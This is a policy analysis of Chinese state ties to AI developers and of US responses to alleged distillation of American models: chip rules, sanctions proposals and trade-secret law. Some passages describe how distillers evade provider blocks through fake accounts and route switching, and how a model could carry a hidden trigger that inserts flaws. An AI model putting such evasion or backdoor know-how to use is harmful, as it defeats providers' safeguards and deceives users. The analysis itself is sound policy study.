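The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with three or more party members, and company law requires employers to accommodate it. In state-owned companies, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In private companies, the party organisation has a weaker formal role. It promotes party policy, oversees compliance with the law, and can report to party officials outside the company.

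A committee member who objected to a model's release could therefore cause trouble for a founder even without a vote. But no published account describes a party committee deciding what DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai should train or release. Having a committee is also poor evidence of influence, because nearly every large Chinese company has one, including those outside the technology industry.

### Travel limits

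The government has restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, since early 2026, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report relayed by InternetUA. In September officials began telling some founders and executives that their spouses and children also needed Beijing's permission to leave the country, even for short trips. The sources said the government planned to extend the restrictions to more people.

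Later, published rules explicitly gave the State Council, China's cabinet, the authority from 15 September 2026 to stop people leaving the country if they endanger "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Citizens who break the law abroad can be banned from leaving the country for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told the news agency AFP that only actual cases would show outsiders how Beijing interprets its wide powers.

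If Bloomberg's sources are right, officials were controlling travel for months before these rules took effect, so published regulations don't show everything the state does to AI companies. Travel approval also gives officials leverage over other matters, since a founder who wants to meet customers in Singapore has a reason to stay on good terms with them. None of the reports describes officials using that leverage, and the stated aim is to keep people and know-how in China.

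### The Manus deal

Beijing acted for the same purpose when it blocked Meta's purchase of the start-up Manus, which makes an AI agent, a program that can browse the web and write reports by itself. Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, closed its Chinese offices in 2025 and moved to Singapore, which allowed it to avoid US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Meta bought Manus that December for more than $2 billion.

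Chinese authorities began investigating Meta's purchase of Manus almost immediately. Meta said the deal had "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026), but in April 2026 China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered the company to undo it. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus by June.

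Separating Manus from Meta took until August. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that Manus then announced it would delete some users' data from the period after the sale. By September its founders were running it again, but it was still unclear who would own it. China Money Network reported that Tencent was in talks to become the largest shareholder.

Beijing's reversal of Meta's completed purchase of Manus is the strongest documented use of state power over a Chinese-founded AI company. The buyer was American, and Manus was based in Singapore. Meta had its own reasons to comply, since advertisers in China supplied about 11% of its revenue in 2024. The state-run China Daily called the reversal "rare", so the case doesn't show that officials supervise ordinary deals this closely. Officials decided who could own Manus, but there is no sign that they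 told it what to build.

### The investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot

Anthropic's September 2026 report embarrassed the Chinese government as well as the companies Anthropic accused. If DeepSeek and Moonshot were secretly passing customers' requests to Claude, they were also sending Chinese data to an American company. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that the CAC summoned all seven companies named in the report, then focused on those two. The CAC can order a product withdrawn without going to court. As of 22 September, it had not decided on any penalty, and neither company had commented publicly.

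Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reports that officials feared the companies had exposed sensitive military, police and business data. The officials sent staff to both offices to question executives and employees. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources who spoke to The Information.

Alibaba had by far the most exchanges with Claude in Anthropic's count, but the CAC did not focus on it. So the regulator seems to have worried much more about data leaving China than about companies copying American models. That fits a government that tolerates distillation better than one that planned the whole operation, because a planner would presumably have told the companies to keep police files out of it. The state could still have encouraged distillation without knowing how the companies did it, and one agency may not know what another has approved.

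### Government and military use

The Chinese state is also a customer, and its relationship with a model's developer can take three forms. In a download, an agency runs open weights itself, perhaps with a contractor's help, and the developer may never know. In a service, the agency or someone working for it uses the developer's app or API. In a collaboration, the developer's own staff adapt the model or provide support for the agency's purpose.

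Research on military procurement mostly can't distinguish between these. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards published by the People's Liberation Army (PLA). It found that the PLA buys widely from private business, with many young private companies winning contracts alongside the traditional state-owned arms makers. But the awards date from 2023 and 2024, before R1 appeared, so they provide little evidence of how the PLA uses today's leading models.

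In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek. That October, Reuters reported that it had seen about a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Jamestown, a Washington think tank, found that such notices became more frequent during the year. However, a tender is only a request for bids, and because DeepSeek's weights are public, a contractor can install them for the PLA without the company's involvement.

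The same distinction applies to SCSP's evidence that the state uses DeepSeek and Qwen. The documented uses mostly date from 2025 and 2026, after R1 came out. The government seems to have adopted these models once they were good, and the ownership records show the same pattern in its investments.

Anthropic supplied some of the most detailed cases because, it says, the requests ended up at Claude. A user who Anthropic assessed was probably affiliated with the PLA gave Moonshot's Kimi surveillance footage records from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether one tracked person was behaving abnormally. Engineers building a system for a city police force used DeepSeek to make a tool that checks people's movements against police records. Both cases involve customers using a service, and they don't show that Moonshot or DeepSeek knew what those customers were doing.

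In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and that more than 150 procurement records mentioned the company. Reuters could not verify this. The records alone would not show that DeepSeek's staff provided support, because the mentions could come from contractors using the company's freely available model weights.

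The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had made a broader case against DeepSeek in *DeepSeek Unmasked* (April 2025), accusing it of sending Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, censoring answers and distilling American models. If true, these would be good reasons to keep the app off government phones, but they don't establish that DeepSeek worked for the army.

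The Commerce Department put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on its entity list in January 2025. It accused the company of helping to modernise China's military through AI research but published no detailed evidence. Z.ai did sell private installations to government agencies, but that is separate from the military allegation. In a memo later that year, the White House accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military with operations against American targets. The Financial Times reported the memo but could not verify it.

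| Allegation or case | Relationship | Strength of public evidence | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLA tenders mention DeepSeek and Qwen | Download, or a contractor's service | Good for interest in the models, weak for the developers' involvement | None known on the tenders |
| DeepSeek willingly helped the military | Collaboration | An unnamed official's statement and unverified records | DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters |
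| Likely PLA user on Kimi | Service | Detailed, but only from Anthropic | Moonshot had not commented by 22 September 2026 |
| Police contractors on DeepSeek | Service | Detailed, but only from Anthropic | DeepSeek had not commented by 22 September 2026 |
| Zhipu helped military modernisation | Collaboration | An official finding without published details | Zhipu said it had no factual basis |
| Alibaba helped military operations | Collaboration | A memo the newspaper could not verify | Alibaba called the claims completely false |

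The best-supported cases in the table are the ones that require the least from the developer, and military use of a model doesn't by itself show that its developer cooperated. In 2024 researchers, some of them at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described building a military chatbot called ChatBIT on Meta's Llama. Meta had not authorised this, and hardly anyone took it as evidence that Meta was working for the Chinese army.

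### The same tests for American companies

The US government has counterparts to several of these powers, though most are narrower.

| Power | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before launch | Required for public AI services | No general federal licence for chatbots |
| Control of answers | Binding rules for public services | A 2025 executive order on "ideological neutrality" covers models that federal agencies buy |
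| Secret demands for data | Intelligence agencies can require help | The FBI can demand some customer records and forbid the company to reveal it; the company can go to court |
| Reversing a sale | Meta had to give up Manus | A Chinese company had to sell the dating app Grindr in 2020 |
| Travel | Top AI staff, and some relatives, reportedly need permission | People with security clearances need approval for private foreign trips |

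The American companies' military ties are closer and much better documented. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These collaborations are public. American officials have alleged that DeepSeek works with China's military, but they have not publicly demonstrated it.

The US military has also reportedly used American models in war. Its Maven system, made by Palantir, helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's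 Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had in the school strike.

Military use alone doesn't make an AI company an arm of the state, and this is as true of DeepSeek, despite the tenders that mention it, as of Anthropic with its Pentagon contracts. A government can buy a company's product, or even use it to select targets, without deciding how the company trains its next model or whether it publishes the weights.

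The parallel is weaker when a company wants to refuse. Google chose not to renew its Maven contract in 2018 after thousands of employees protested. Anthropic fared worse in February 2026, when the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government make companies put its orders first. The day before the war began, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. The Pentagon also declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain.

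The American government also punishes AI companies that refuse it. But Anthropic published its reasons, sued, and in March persuaded a federal judge in California to block the measures temporarily. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it heard the case. No Chinese AI company is known to have publicly refused the Chinese military or taken a security agency to court. Perhaps none has had reason to, but Alibaba's experience would discourage them from trying. In 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the stock market listing of its affiliate Ant Group at the last minute, and they later fined Alibaba $2.8 billion.

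Journalists also make a difference, and the public knows about Minab partly because American officials talked to them. The American government can still keep secrets, though. Yahoo fought a surveillance order in 2007 and 2008 and lost in a court whose proceedings stayed secret for years. An American company can resist, but it may lose, and outsiders may not hear about it until much later.

### Whether the state directed distillation or release

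No public evidence shows a Chinese official ordering a company to distil an American model or to publish its own weights. Anthropic blames the companies and does not allege that officials gave them orders. The three US agencies said only that the Chinese government was probably aware. The July talks about limiting foreign downloads are the only reported case of government pressure clearly for or against releasing weights, and that pressure was for restriction.

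This lack of evidence matters because Beijing's dealings with AI companies leak fairly often. In 2026 alone, reporters learned of the travel approvals, the CAC's summons and the talks about downloads. A distillation campaign directed across six or seven rival companies would have involved many people, including engineers who move between employers. The absence of any leak is therefore moderate evidence against an order to the whole industry, but much weaker evidence against a quiet request to one founder.

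The case that the state tolerates distillation is stronger. The CAC has known about the allegations since September at the latest and could withdraw a company's chatbot from the market, but it chose to investigate the leak of Chinese data instead. Reuters' source said Moonshot moved on to distilling Google's and Meta's models that autumn, which would have been soon after officials visited its offices to ask about Claude.

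## How claims about distillation and state ties shape US policy

The measures that Washington adopted against Chinese AI developers in 2026 are based on what the companies allegedly did or on where their parent companies are headquartered. None of them depends on proof that Beijing ordered any copying. Claims about the state matter more in the speeches made for these measures, and in some harsher measures that officials have so far only considered.

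### From a memo to a threat of sanctions

The White House memo NSTM-4 of 23 April 2026 went to the heads of federal departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. In it, Michael Kratsios blamed "foreign entities, principally based in China" for industrial-scale distillation. Defense One (2026) notes that the memo named no companies. Axios described the memo as accusing "China-backed actors", a stronger claim than Kratsios made.

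Kratsios promised to share information about the campaigns with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop good defensive practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" for holding the culprits accountable. Only the last promise could hurt a Chinese company, and it didn't commit the government to any particular measure. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, a Lawfare column, Uren (2026) compares the plan to the ineffective steps Washington took during two decades of Chinese intellectual property theft. Uren mainly objects that Kratsios left out chip export controls, the strongest tool available. Uren suspects he omitted them because President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping about two weeks after the column appeared.

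The State Department was blunter, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable that asked American diplomats around the world to raise distillation with their host governments. The cable was meant to warn of the risks of using distilled models and to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up" (quoted in Collins, *‘Extraction and distillation’*). The department also sent a formal protest to Beijing. The cable conflated the dispute over training data with the risk to users. A model isn't dangerous to a customer in Jakarta merely because Anthropic objects to how its developer got the training data. The customer would need to know whether the model is less safe, or whether using it could lead to legal trouble.

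On 22 April, the day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require the government to assess such campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

One measure that officials prepared, adding DeepSeek to the entity list, was based on a state tie. Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, reports that the White House held back to avoid raising tensions before Trump met Xi. If that is right, the listing was stopped for diplomatic reasons rather than for lack of evidence.

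After Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July, the administration distinguished open models, which it supports, from covert distillation, which it wants to punish. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and entity listings would be "on the table" for Chinese companies whose covert distillation crossed into theft, Axios reports. Bessent also said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones. A watermark is a pattern that a developer hides in its model's text to recognise it later. Finding one in Kimi would be good evidence that Kimi had learned from an American model's output, but it would not show who collected the output or whether they lied to get it.

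The line drawn in July between permitted and forbidden distillation is unclear in some cases. Axios describes the forbidden kind as industrial in scale and conducted through fake accounts, evasive access or violations of the provider's terms. If a Chinese lab bought a million answers under its own name from a reseller that didn't vet its customers, then trained on them, it would probably have broken the provider's terms but deceived nobody. Fedasiuk would leave such a breach to the civil courts and keep sanctions for fraud, but under the definition Axios reports, the lab could face sanctions.

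The September joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI added more detail about tactics than about policy. It describes developers who buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams. They also use software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one, and they check the quality of the answers in case the provider has started to tamper with them. The agencies recommended ways to reduce the damage, but these recommendations are not binding. The advisory also says the Chinese government is likely aware of the activity, but that does not affect the defences, since a lab closes a fraudulent account in the same way whether or not the government knows about it.

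In October, lawmakers from both parties proposed a bill that would have NIST, the government's standards institute, write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The same month, Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Washington had put no Chinese developer on the entity list over distillation. No such listing or sanctions had become public by early December.

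### The November chip rule

The most forceful step of the year had little to do with distillation. Since 2009 BIS, the Commerce Department's export control office, had held that renting out computing power is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence to receive advanced American chips, but the same company could rent those chips from a Malaysian owner. The licence requirement dates from 2023, and BIS restated it in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

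The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who exports, resells or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

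"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. To get a chip's score, one multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

990 × 16 = 15,840 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 chips

If 758 H200s ran at 40% of their top speed, a reasonable assumption for a training run, they would perform about 2.6 × 10²² operations a day. At that rate, it would take more than five months to match Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Kimi K2 Thinking, a 2025 model, and over ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Without a licence, a Chinese developer can therefore still rent enough chips to adapt a model or serve a modest number of customers, but not to train a frontier model in any useful time.

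The rule counts data centres together if their owner has networked them to work as one. A developer might still stay within the rule by renting 700 chips in each of ten unconnected centres. This would help it answer users' questions, which each centre can do alone, but would help much less with a large training run, in which the chips have to exchange data constantly.

The rule also applies to chips already abroad. Data centres that were serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will judge applications case by case, so it could approve many. It exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media because it believes they do not pose the same threat. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient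 is an American company or its subsidiary and the exporter meets reporting requirements.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the rule on the grounds that models trained on these chips could help a hostile government with weapons development, cyber-espionage, disinformation and "algorithmic theft". BIS doesn't have to show that a particular customer has done any of this, so a Chinese start-up that had never queried Claude would face the same limit as Moonshot. The justification would still hold if every accusation of distillation proved false, or if Beijing were shown never to have given a developer an order. It does depend on the Chinese state being able to use what private companies build, and the evidence for that is good, since anyone can download their models.

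The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and told BIS to issue it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It came out during a dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Bessent had said that the Commerce Department acted too late against Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. BIS also skipped the usual notice and comment period, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule is already in force, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

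A later administration could withdraw the rule as quickly as this one issued it. The Remote Access Security Act would put controls on remote access into law. The House has passed it, and two Republicans and two Democrats back the Senate version, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

Critics doubt that more restriction will work. CEPA's *America’s AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* points to Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's R1 and concludes that the strategy "has shown its limits". But Moonshot, K3's developer, trains on rented computers abroad, so K3 shows what a Chinese company could do while such rentals were available. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects much longer gaps between its major models if it loses all such access.

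### What each proposal would have to prove

Commentators have proposed much more than the US government has done. The table lists what the government or an AI lab would have to establish before acting on each proposal.

| Proposal | What it requires about the company | What it requires about the Chinese state |
|---|---|---|
| Entity list | Reasonable cause to believe that it threatens US security or foreign policy interests | Nothing |
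| Sanctions under emergency powers | A foreign threat that the president declares an emergency, and conduct that fits the order | Nothing |
| Lists of Chinese military companies | Military links, or work in the defence or surveillance sector | A military or security tie, but not direction |
| Criminal charges | Fraudulent access or theft of a trade secret, beyond reasonable doubt | Nothing, except for one espionage offence |
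| Identity checks and shared threat data | Suspicious use of an account | Nothing |
| Limits on using Chinese models | That the model or service is risky | For data risks, the legal power to demand data |
| Money for American open models | Nothing | Nothing |

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* has the most developed plan for punishing the companies. The plan is meant to change their behavior, so it applies pressure in phases and includes conditions for lifting it.

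First, the Commerce Department would put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the entity list and normally refuse licences to supply them. That would override the policy of judging sales of chips like the H200 to Chinese companies case by case. The legal standard for listing a company requires only "specific and articulable facts". Evidence of thousands of fake accounts would probably meet it if the government could confirm Anthropic's records.

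Z.ai, which has been on the entity list since January 2025, is a rough test of what a listing does. It has since released several strong models and come to earn about $1.8 billion a year, and the three US agencies allege that it was distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus in 2026. So the listing neither crippled the company nor deterred it from copying. But Washington had listed Z.ai over military research, and giving up distillation would not obviously have got it off the list. This supports Just Security's view that a penalty needs clear conditions for its removal. Listed Chinese companies have also set up new subsidiaries within weeks to keep buying. The November rule is harder to evade this way because it depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters.

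In the second phase, the president would declare a national emergency over the misappropriation of American AI under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. He could then bar American cloud companies from renting training computers to the listed developers, and freeze the assets of individual engineers and the proxy operators who sell disguised access. The proxy operators may be the best targets in the plan, because one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and the evidence against it doesn't depend on what any developer did with the answers.

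Full blocking sanctions on the developers would come last. Americans could no longer do business with Moonshot, which would end their Kimi subscriptions. Large American hosting companies could not sign the commercial agreement that K3's licence requires of them. The sanctions would hurt Moonshot badly, since most of its new users are outside China, but they would not remove the copies of K3 already on American computers.

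The second phase also includes the two military lists, which are the weakest part of the plan. Just Security argues that China's policy of moving civilian technology into the military and the army's purchases of commercial AI could justify listing a company. By that standard, Meta would have qualified for a listing when Chinese military researchers built a chatbot on Llama. A listing should be based on evidence that the company's own staff helped the military.

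### Theft, fraud and the courts

Officials often call the copying intellectual property theft, which would be hard to prove in court. American copyright law protects only works with a human author, so it doesn't cover a model's answers as such. Fedasiuk thinks trade-secret law fits better. He argues that the secret is the behaviour that someone can reconstruct from millions of answers, rather than any single answer.

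One objection to treating a model's answers as trade secrets is that the company sells them to the public. Fedasiuk replies that customers have to log in, pay, stay within usage limits and accept terms of service. Just Security considers the question too unsettled to build a policy on. American trade-secret law also lets people reverse-engineer a product they obtained honestly, so a prosecutor would have to focus on how the developer got access, not on the distillation itself.

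Just Security and Fedasiuk both point to fraud-related laws. Just Security suggests that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, may be a more direct fit because the developers used false credentials to get around restrictions. Fedasiuk adds wire fraud as a possible charge.

The Economic Espionage Act is the one law under which Beijing's role could decide which charge prosecutors bring. One of its two offences requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. The other, ordinary theft of trade secrets, requires only an intent to benefit someone other than the owner, so prosecutors could use it against a purely commercial copier. They would still have trouble getting a defendant into a US court, particularly now that Beijing reportedly decides whether leading AI staff may travel.

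Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies has recommended a new law against intentional distillation that violates terms of service. Such a law would remove much of the legal doubt, but it would let a company decide what counts as a crime by editing its terms of service. It could also apply to American start-ups, since they too train on other companies' outputs.

### Defences that need no verdict on Beijing

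Fedasiuk calls the American labs' interfaces "embarrassingly porous" and argues that a company whose models' answers are strategic assets should guard them accordingly. Without a sanctions order, labs could check customers' identities before selling them large volumes of answers. The same check would apply to a Chinese developer, a proxy or a Californian competitor.

Because almost all customers are honest, even an accurate detection system can flag mostly honest customers. Suppose a lab has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers, and its system catches 95% of distillers while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It will flag 950 distillers and 9,990 innocent customers, who make up more than nine in ten of those flagged. If the lab closed all the flagged accounts, it would lose good customers, and researchers who run large automated tests would probably suffer most. Asking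 flagged customers for proof of identity instead would take most of them a few minutes. A determined distiller can hire people with genuine documents, but that costs more than inventing names.

Sharing data among labs can also help them detect distillers who spread their requests over several providers so that none sees the whole pattern. A distiller whose account OpenAI closes may still have one at Google. But if one lab wrongly flags a customer, sharing could cost that customer access to all of them. Labs would do better to share payment details and network addresses as grounds for a closer look than to share a list of people to ban.

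Labs can also make their models' answers less useful for distillation. In October Anthropic stopped users from altering earlier parts of a conversation, which Zhou says makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot suggest that such measures have had some effect. According to Just Security, they are probably not enough, because distillers replace banned accounts within hours and lose almost nothing when a lab catches them.

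Errors are more serious when the government acts on them. A company sanctioned by mistake may lose its foreign business before anyone checks the records, whereas a wrongly flagged customer can write to support. Most of the public evidence against particular companies also comes from their American competitors. Fedasiuk wants CAISI, or a similar independent body, to learn to verify attacks and distinguish them from training on public data. It should be able to do this before the government imposes sanctions.

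### A start-up that runs Kimi on American servers

Limits on the use of Chinese models raise different questions because they usually restrict Americans. For example, a start-up in Denver that sells software for reviewing construction contracts might download Kimi K3's weights, run them on rented servers in Oregon and train the model further on its own examples, without ever using Moonshot's API.

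If the start-up used Moonshot's API, Moonshot would receive every customer contract. Downloading the model keeps the contracts in Oregon, beyond the reach of China's National Intelligence Law. This removes the risk almost entirely, as long as the engineers are careful with the software around the model. An AI agent that can open web pages can also send data to them, so the start-up should block connections that the product doesn't need.

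Hidden behaviour remains a risk. A developer could train a model to act normally until it meets a particular phrase, then insert a security flaw into code or overlook a clause in a contract. Fedasiuk notes that audits can't reliably find such tampering. CrowdStrike found that political details made DeepSeek's R1 write worse code, which shows that a trigger can exist without anyone having planned it. R1 is another company's model, though, so the finding isn't direct evidence about Kimi. The start-up can test K3 on contracts whose problems it already knows, have a person check important results and keep the model away from passwords. These steps can reduce the damage but can't rule out a trigger. There is no proof that a closed American model is free of triggers either, but its developer is subject to American courts.

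Any slanted answers that training produced remain too, because the start-up avoids only the filters on Moonshot's own servers. A tool that looks for missing payment dates will seldom have to answer questions about Taiwan, but the developer of a history tutor built on the same weights would have to test for slant and perhaps use another model, because such questions would come up every week.

The start-up keeps the weights it has, but it still depends on Moonshot and Beijing for newer ones. Moonshot may keep K4 closed, or Beijing may stop its release, and either would leave the start-up with an ageing model. It could switch to another model, but it would have to repeat its training and tests.

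US policy now also creates risk for the start-up. If it grew large enough to need a commercial agreement with Moonshot, blocking sanctions could make that agreement illegal. US trade-secret law can also apply to someone who uses a secret they have reason to know was stolen. Whether a downloaded model could count as a stolen secret is untested, but a cautious lawyer would raise the possibility after Kratsios's public accusation.

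A general ban would stop the start-up from using K3, even though the start-up has already removed the data risk that the ban is meant to prevent. Fedasiuk instead proposes that the Federal Trade Commission require AI services to disclose which model they are built on and where they process users' data. The start-up's customers could then decide for themselves whether to use its product, and government agencies could enforce their own bans on buying products built on Chinese models. He concedes that companies looking for the lowest price will keep using Chinese models.

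A label would not reduce dependence, so Fedasiuk wants public money for American open models. The CREATE AI Act, which a House committee passed unanimously in June, would support shared computers for researchers, and he would reserve part of them for open models. The Pentagon could also promise to buy services built on such models, as it once bought early computer chips. A federal task force estimated that the shared computing programme would cost $2.6 billion over six years, enough for 13 training runs at $200 million each if it paid for nothing else. The proposal would be about as useful whether or not Moonshot copied Claude. One drawback is that Chinese developers could legally download the American models and learn from them.

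### The price of acting

Losing access to Chinese models would raise costs much more for some American users than for others. At July 2026 blended prices, a company using a billion tokens a month would pay $6,000 for Kimi K3 and $11,250 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-6 Astra at its lowest setting was cheaper per task than K3, so a careful K3 user might lose nothing by switching to it. Someone who runs simple tasks on DeepSeek's V4 Flash could pay many times more. Fedasiuk argues that protecting OpenAI and Anthropic from theft is in the national interest but protecting them from competition is not. Sanctioning a company for fraud fits that distinction better than banning its products, though full blocking sanctions would come close to a ban.

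The American labs' own conduct makes it awkward to call distillation "theft". Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books it had used for training, and Elon Musk accused it of "stealing training data at massive scale". Fedasiuk replies that authors could sue Anthropic and be paid, while no court would make Moonshot pay Anthropic. Just Security argues that the government's security interest doesn't depend on the labs' innocence. Both replies are sound as arguments for sanctions on grounds of fraud or security, but neither gives the labs much of a moral claim to their models' answers.

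Tighter chip controls may also push Chinese developers towards Huawei. According to Uren, DeepSeek tried to train its V4 model on Huawei's chips, failed and went back to Nvidia's. Uren considers the long delay evidence that the controls work. DeepSeek does use Huawei chips to run the finished model, and a company that can also train models on them will be much less vulnerable to new US controls. Still, Beijing was already rationing Nvidia's chips before BIS restricted chip rentals, so developers would be under pressure to use Chinese chips whatever Washington did. The controls probably slow Chinese developers for now but leave the US with somewhat less influence over them later, and nobody has a good estimate of either effect.

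Beijing has threatened countermeasures. American AI labs sell little in China, so Beijing can't hurt them much directly. But it could restrict exports of critical minerals, as it has done before, and the United States has almost no capacity to separate heavy rare earths, which are used in magnets and weapons. Just Security recommends that Washington tie each penalty to documented conduct and say how a company could end it. That might give Beijing less reason to retaliate, but the United States would still be vulnerable to export restrictions.

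Fear of Beijing's reaction seems to have held Washington back more than doubts about the evidence. It reportedly kept DeepSeek off the entity list, and by Trump's account it may have delayed action against Megaspeed. But it didn't stop BIS from announcing the rule on rented chips on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia expecting to meet Xi again.

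## What state involvement means for slowing down or agreeing limits

On the same trip to Asia, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, but they did not agree on anything that would slow down either country's labs. The usual American objection to slowing down is that China would take the lead.

### The rivalry argument

1. The country with the most advanced AI will gain a decisive advantage in military and economic power.
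2. Chinese developers are close behind American ones.
3. They would not slow down if American developers did.
4. Therefore the United States must not slow down.

*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) criticizes *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive called for slower improvement in AI models so that safety work could keep up. Yet Anthropic accepts much of Leavy's argument. It has written that democracies must lead in AI, and Amodei's essay warns against leaving the technology to authoritarian powers.

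The first premise is vague about what counts as a lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities matter, how large a lead has to be, and how a slightly better model would result in military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the usual answer in Washington, which is that whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as people across most work, wins.

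A short lead could matter that much if AI took over AI research. If research then ran five times as fast, a country that got there four months before its rival would make as much progress in those months as it would have made in 20 months at the old pace. But this situation, where the first premise is most convincing, is also where racing is most dangerous, because it is where people most fear losing control of AI. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh everything else.

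The second premise is broadly true, since most public estimates put Chinese models four to seven months behind American ones. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead". People draw opposite conclusions from this. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that making advanced AI safe will take many years of slower development. No American lead is that long, so Lifland wants an agreement with China.

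### If Chinese progress depends on American models

The third premise treats China's pace as independent of America's. Distillation makes that doubtful, because a student model's developer needs a teacher.

Suppose both countries' best models now improve by 14 points a year on the Epoch index, with China 5 points behind, and American labs halve their pace. If a share *d* of Chinese progress depends on new American models, and that share also halves, then

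Chinese pace = 14 × (1 − *d*/2) points a year.

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on new American models | Chinese pace (points a year) | Time to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 9 months |
| 10% | 13.3 | 10 months |
| 50% | 10.5 | 17 months |
| 90% | 7.7 | 7 years |

The shares are hypothetical, and the calculation ignores the difficulty of overtaking a model by copying it. It also ignores the delay before an American slowdown would affect Chinese developers, who could go on learning from models already on sale. But it shows how much the rivalry argument depends on distillation being unimportant. If distillation is the core of Chinese developers' strategy, as the three US agencies allege, an American slowdown would slow China a great deal. The rivalry argument is stronger if distillation is only one factor, as people defending the Chinese companies told Reuters.

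A supporter of the rivalry argument could answer that Washington should stop the copying and keep developing AI at full speed, which would slow only China. That position is consistent, but the supporter has to give up the claim that nothing America does affects China's pace.

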